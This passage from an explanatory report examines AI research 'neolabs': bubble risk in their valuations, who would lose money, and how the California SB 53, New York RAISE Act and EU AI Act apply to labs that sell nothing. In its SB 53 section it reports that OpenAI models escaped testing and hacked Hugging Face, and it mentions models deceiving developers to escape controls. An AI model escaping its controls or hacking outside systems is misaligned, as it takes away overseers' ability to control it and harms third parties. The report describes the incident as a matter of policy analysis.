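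Marks describes a bubble as excessive optimism about a development that may be real. He admits that it takes judgement to decide when optimism has become excessive. An investment can lose money without having been part of a bubble, since a fair bet can also lose.

#### The sceptics

Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis said on a podcast that parts of the AI industry were probably in a bubble. He gave the example of startups that "basically haven't even got going yet" raising seed rounds at valuations of tens of billions of dollars, and guessed that this was not sustainable, "at least not in general" (ITPro, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of...*).

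Only three of the twelve companies on Etzioni's list were valued above $10 billion, so the description doesn't fit most neolabs. But those three account for almost two thirds of the combined valuation. Hassabis was also talking about competitors that had hired many of his researchers. He was less worried about large technology companies, including his own, because they have established businesses.

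Marks criticizes investors for justifying the price with what he calls "lottery-ticket thinking". His example is the chip startup Etched, which raised $120 million. Suppose that money bought the whole company, and that Etched had one chance in a thousand of becoming worth $1 trillion. The average payoff would be $1 billion, more than eight times the cost, so it seems foolish not to invest.

He doesn't object to the method, which he says leading venture capitalists use every day "to great effect". He worries that people thinking about a trillion-dollar prize stop checking whether the odds are reasonable. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a thousand from a chance of one in ten thousand, yet at one in ten thousand the same investment loses 17% on average. If the $120 million bought only 12% of Etched, investors would just break even at one in a thousand.

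To justify their valuations, the most expensive neolabs need a much better chance of a huge payoff than a lottery ticket offers. If investors buy into a lab at $32 billion and are later diluted by half, it needs a better than 6% chance of reaching $1 trillion for them to break even on average.

Ashu Garg suspects that most neolabs' research will leave them only slightly ahead of existing models. If he is right, investors would still lose money at a lower price, though they would lose less. *AI Is Going Back to the Lab*, a summary of Clark's report, says several other investors were also sceptical.

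Some researchers may share these doubts. Clark reported, in a passage that The Lowdown Blog (2026) reposted, that researchers were realising the chance to raise large sums quickly might not last. That gives them a reason to start a company now, even if their idea isn't ready.

#### The believers

The strongest reply is that the biggest AI companies have repeatedly grown more than sceptics thought possible. *Why $1B Exits are Dead* (George and Clark, 2026) discusses why today's startups may end up worth far more than most investors expect. Clark here is David Clark of the investment firm VenCap, not the Journal's Kate Clark. David George is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in at least four of the companies on Etzioni's list.

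Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion later that year (Garfinkle, 2025, *The AI boom is driving valuations sky-high almost overnight*). The company now hopes to list on the stock market at $1.5 trillion. Several of its investors think that is unrealistic, and one has suggested about $1 trillion, which would still be 16 times the March 2025 valuation. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has also grown, to about 12 times what it was a year earlier, according to Deutscher.

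This shows that investors can make ten times their money even when the starting price already looked high. But Anthropic had a popular product when it was valued at $61.5 billion, and most neolabs have none. Tom Biegala of Bison Ventures told Garfinkle that investors sometimes "fall into a trap" of assuming every new AI model company will resemble OpenAI or Anthropic. He describes the new companies' high valuations as the price of an option on that outcome, and he expects losses.

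Leonis takes a middle view. In the version Sina Tech published, it expects the boom to settle without a general collapse, as governments, large companies and venture funds each move towards the labs that suit them. That would keep research funded, but it wouldn't prevent losses at a venture fund that had already paid a price only a government could justify.

Marks discusses a book in which Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that some bubbles speed up progress because they pay for many experiments at once. He agrees, but adds that these bubbles also destroy investors' wealth. He quotes Warren Buffett's remark that the car changed America, yet only three of about 2,000 car companies survived. Neolabs could likewise be good for science and still be a bad investment.

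### How can some investors profit if the group loses?

The easiest way to profit is to buy early. Suppose a larger company bought Ineffable Intelligence for $2.5 billion, about half its announced valuation. On the usual terms, and if no new shares had been issued, the investors who paid $1.1 billion would only get their money back. The holders of the other 66 million shares would split the remaining $1.4 billion, or about $21 a share. Investors in the first share sale paid about $1 a share, so they would get back about 21 times what they paid.

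Huxiu's version of the Forbes article names Sequoia as one of those early buyers. A person familiar with the deal said Sequoia invested most of its money at the higher price, so its average return would be much lower than 21 times.

Investors can also sell before anyone knows whether the research works. The January investors in Flapping Airplanes paid $180 million for shares worth about $600 million at October's price. If they could sell 30% of those shares at that price, they would recover their money and keep the other 70%, and the buyers would take on the risk. Forbes reports that some late investors will pay very high prices partly because they hope to resell while enthusiasm is still high. But private companies often restrict such sales, and there may be no buyers when everyone wants to sell.

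Fund managers also earn fees, commonly 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any profit. A $1 billion fund that charged 2% for ten years would pay its managers $200 million even if every investment failed. The managers share in the gains but bear few of the losses, which makes long shots more attractive to them than to their clients. They still have a reason to be careful, because a firm with poor results may struggle to raise its next fund.

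Nvidia, which owns shares in 34 of the 119 labs in the Leonis study, also profits from its chip sales.

### Who would bear the losses?

Most of the money in a venture fund belongs to its clients, such as pension funds, universities and charities. They would bear most of the losses, along with the companies, governments and rich individuals who invest directly.

Some public pension funds also buy shares in labs themselves. Lila Sciences, a Massachusetts company, builds automated laboratories run by AI. In June 2026 it was in talks to raise about $2 billion, with CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund, as one of two main investors, according to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*. The terms were not final, but the planned valuation was $8.5 billion before the new money, up from about $1.3 billion eight months earlier. The State of Michigan's retirement system invested much earlier, in the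 $200 million seed round that closed in March 2025, Sacra reports. If Lila did badly, Michigan would probably lose less than CalPERS for each dollar invested.

British taxpayers have a stake in Ineffable Intelligence through the British Business Bank and Sovereign AI, a state-backed fund for British AI companies. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) gives the size of Sovereign AI as £500 million. If the fund lost everything, the loss would be about £7 for each person in the UK. CalPERS manages more than $500 billion, so losing $2 billion would cost it less than 0.4% of its assets. These losses would be embarrassing, but they wouldn't threaten anyone's pension. Even if the shares do badly, a government may still benefit in other ways, such as by keeping researchers in the country.

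Employees are less protected, because many have accepted lower pay in exchange for options, and they can't spread their careers over a hundred companies.

The damage would probably not spread far beyond these groups. Neolabs have raised most of their money by selling shares, and a shareholder who loses everything doesn't default on anyone else. O'Leary argues that shares are the right way to fund this kind of contest, because a lender earns only interest from the winner, which can't cover the losses on the others. Data centres are a greater danger, since their owners often borrow to build them. If many neolabs stopped paying rent at once, some of those owners could struggle to repay their debts, though neolabs rent far less computing power than the largest AI companies do.

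### What signs would tell a sound bet from a bubble?

| What to watch | Suggests a costly but sound bet | Suggests a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Outsiders confirm a lab's results before its price rises | Prices keep rising without published results |
| Revenue | Several labs pass $1 billion a year by about 2030 | Labs keep postponing their first sales |
| Failures | Weak labs close or sell shares more cheaply while strong ones still raise money | Almost every lab raises money at a higher price, and then almost none can |
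| New investors | Experienced outsiders lead rounds after examining the research | Existing investors set the price, or individuals buy shares they can't assess |
| Resale | Early investors keep most of their shares | Early investors sell as soon as they can |
| Debt | Labs pay for research by selling shares | Labs borrow against future sales or funding rounds |

No single sign is conclusive. An early investor might sell shares because its clients need cash, and a lab with excellent results might keep them secret.

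In December 2026 the evidence was mixed. Flapping Airplanes' valuation had risen without published results, but investors had declined to invest in Thinking Machines at a $50 billion valuation. S&P Global analysts had expected money to move away from pure research during the year, but Discovery Loop still raised $1.2 billion. The failures will be easier to judge in 2027 and 2028, when more of the labs have to raise money again.

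## Which AI safety laws reach a lab that sells nothing?

A lab with no sales escapes most of the duties in the main American and European AI safety laws. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the EU's rules for AI models mostly start when a company offers a model to others. A lab could therefore spend billions of investors' dollars on a powerful model, use it only internally, and have almost nothing to report. But probably only a few neolabs train models large enough for the American laws to cover at all.

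### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if its revenue, combined with that of any companies that control it or that it controls, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

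An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. Reaching 10^26 calculations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $174 million at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. Flapping Airplanes could just about have paid for that with the $180 million it raised in January.

The law doesn't define revenue, but the word normally means income from sales, not money raised from investors. Safe Superintelligence would therefore fall below the revenue threshold, even though it has raised about $8 billion. Nvidia's sales wouldn't count towards a lab's total either, unless Nvidia controlled the lab.

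A large frontier developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks from models it uses internally.

A frontier developer below the revenue line has four main duties:

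- When it makes a model available to outsiders, it must publish basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.
- It must not make seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- It must not punish or silence safety staff who report a grave danger or a violation of the law, and it must tell them their rights.

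The state has little power to enforce the first three, because the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general might be able to use a broader law instead, such as California's ban on unlawful business practices. Employees can sue over the fourth.

That fourth duty protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed this group, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes. A lab of 24 people with no safety staff might have nobody who qualifies, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect employees who report violations.

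The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

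#### Is the revenue test a mistake?

Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the two thresholds for giving the law a clear and limited scope. That is a good argument for exempting a university spin-off that trains small models, but a much weaker one for exempting a lab that can spend $174 million on one training run, which can also afford to write a safety plan.

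By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, with the aim that "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" companies. A lab with billions of dollars in the bank is well resourced even if it sells nothing. The legislature would have to enact any change the department recommends. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

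### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was not yet in force in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final amendments in March, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and imposes similar duties. A lab below the revenue threshold has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the New York law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it has no whistleblower section. Its fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, again apply only to large frontier developers.

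The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered more neolabs. It treated a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At the prices above, a single training run at the compute threshold would have cost enough to meet that test. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

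California also raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million before passing the bill, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The change made no difference to labs without revenue, which would have been below either threshold.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first in the country to require independent audits. The audit requirement begins in 2028 and applies only to developers above the same $500 million threshold.

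### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for AI models. Its duties depend on whether a company has placed a general-purpose model on the EU market, and giving a model away in the course of business counts. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point.

Once a model is on the market, its provider has to document how it works and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider then also has to test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with no revenue can still be fined up to €15 million.

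Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. This can happen before training ends, but the Act defines a provider as a company that places its model on the market. A lab with no plans to sell in Europe therefore has a good argument that it doesn't need to report an unreleased model, though a lab that does plan to sell there should probably notify early.

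The Act's introduction also says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Research inside a lab would usually meet that description.

### Can Washington override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal law appeared to override the state laws. An executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order can lead to lawsuits, but overriding a state law normally takes an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised. EPIC, a privacy group, goes further and argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to the title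 of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years, but there was no sign that the bill had passed. Trump also signed an order that month creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

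### One lab under three laws

Suppose a San Francisco lab with no revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 calculations in 2027 and uses it only for its own research.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the lab? | Yes, as a frontier developer | Only if part of the work happens in New York | Probably not |
| Publish a safety plan | No | No | No |
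| Report risks from internal use | No | No | No |
| Publish facts about the model | Not until outsiders can use it | Not until outsiders can use it | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, if covered | No |
| Fine in the law for not reporting one | None | None | None |

California and New York require regular reports on how AI companies use their models internally, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. But only companies with large revenues have to file these reports, so a lab that sells nothing is exempt from them.

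The lab's duties would grow if it started selling. If it opened the model to customers worldwide in March 2027, it would have to publish the basic facts that California requires and meet the EU's requirements for models with systemic risk. If it then earned $600 million by December, it would become a large frontier developer under California law in January 2028, because that status depends on the previous year's revenue.

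### How many labs train at this scale?

No neolab appears to have announced a training run above the American threshold of 10^26 calculations. Thinking Machines has published enough about its Inkling model for a rough estimate. Training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter the model uses, so 41 billion parameters and 45 trillion tokens come to about 1.1 × 10^25. That is about a ninth of the American threshold and just above the European one. Later stages of training would add to the total.

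Mirendil spent less than $10 million on compute to develop its model. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would buy at most about 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below all three thresholds. Safe Superintelligence is the most likely lab to exceed one. If it spent Nvidia's reported $5 billion on renting chips for a year, it could reach 10^26 calculations in about 13 days.

Reflection AI, which wants to build a leading open model, has enough money for such a run, and so do most of the other labs on Etzioni's list in GeekWire. But many neolabs test their ideas on small models or work on narrower models for robots, drugs or materials, which might not count as general-purpose. A reasonable guess is that two to five neolabs have crossed the threshold or will do so in 2027, out of the 40 to 119 that investors have counted.

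The number of developers above the threshold could grow quickly. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says more could cross it as computing improves and investment continues.

Research on efficiency creates the opposite problem. LawAI's comments on California's draft policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warn that better algorithms can make compute thresholds obsolete. If a neolab learned to use a hundredth of the compute to match a model trained with 10^26 calculations, it would need only 10^24. Its model could be as dangerous as a frontier model but would fall below the American thresholds and Europe's threshold for systemic risk. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws.

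### What the labs have promised

When Sutskever and his co-founders launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said it would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They said this would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

Sutskever has since become less firm about the plan. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do and prepare for it. The lab can change its plan at any time, and it doesn't appear to have published any tests a system must pass before the lab calls it safe.

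Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI and Anthropic are. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, which gives them a legal defense if they delay a profitable model for safety reasons. But normally only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and no regulator checks that directors meet it. The lab has also promised to share its safety methods with other developers, and it arranged outside safety tests before the planned release of Inkling 2 Small's parameters.

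Flapping Airplanes doesn't appear to have published a safety policy. That matters less while the company works on small models, but its investors are funding a method that could make powerful models much cheaper to train.

### Does having nothing to sell make a lab safer?

A lab without customers has no launch date to meet and loses no sales if it stops to investigate a problem. It also doesn't give criminals a model to misuse. A company whose revenue depends on keeping up with competitors may find it much harder to delay a release, even if its staff have doubts.

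A lab with no sales has to impress investors when it needs more money, and they may push for a product, as some of Safe Superintelligence's investors reportedly have. If the lab is short of cash, it may be under more pressure than a company with steady sales, because a disappointing year could force it to close.

Secrecy also removes some checks. When a company releases a model, customers and independent testers find faults that its own staff missed. Under Safe Superintelligence's original plan, the public would first see its work when the system was already more capable than people. Nvidia has seen the lab's research, but as an investor and supplier, not as a safety evaluator.

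A model can cause harm even if the company keeps it internal, as the Hugging Face hack showed. The risk may be greatest at labs that want AI to improve AI, because they would rely on their most capable systems internally before anyone else had tested them.

Avoiding sales therefore helps most against rushed releases and misuse by outsiders, and much less against accidents inside the lab. A lab could get most of the benefit without the secrecy by letting independent evaluators test its unreleased models. SB 53 doesn't treat such testing as releasing a model, so the lab wouldn't take on new reporting duties.
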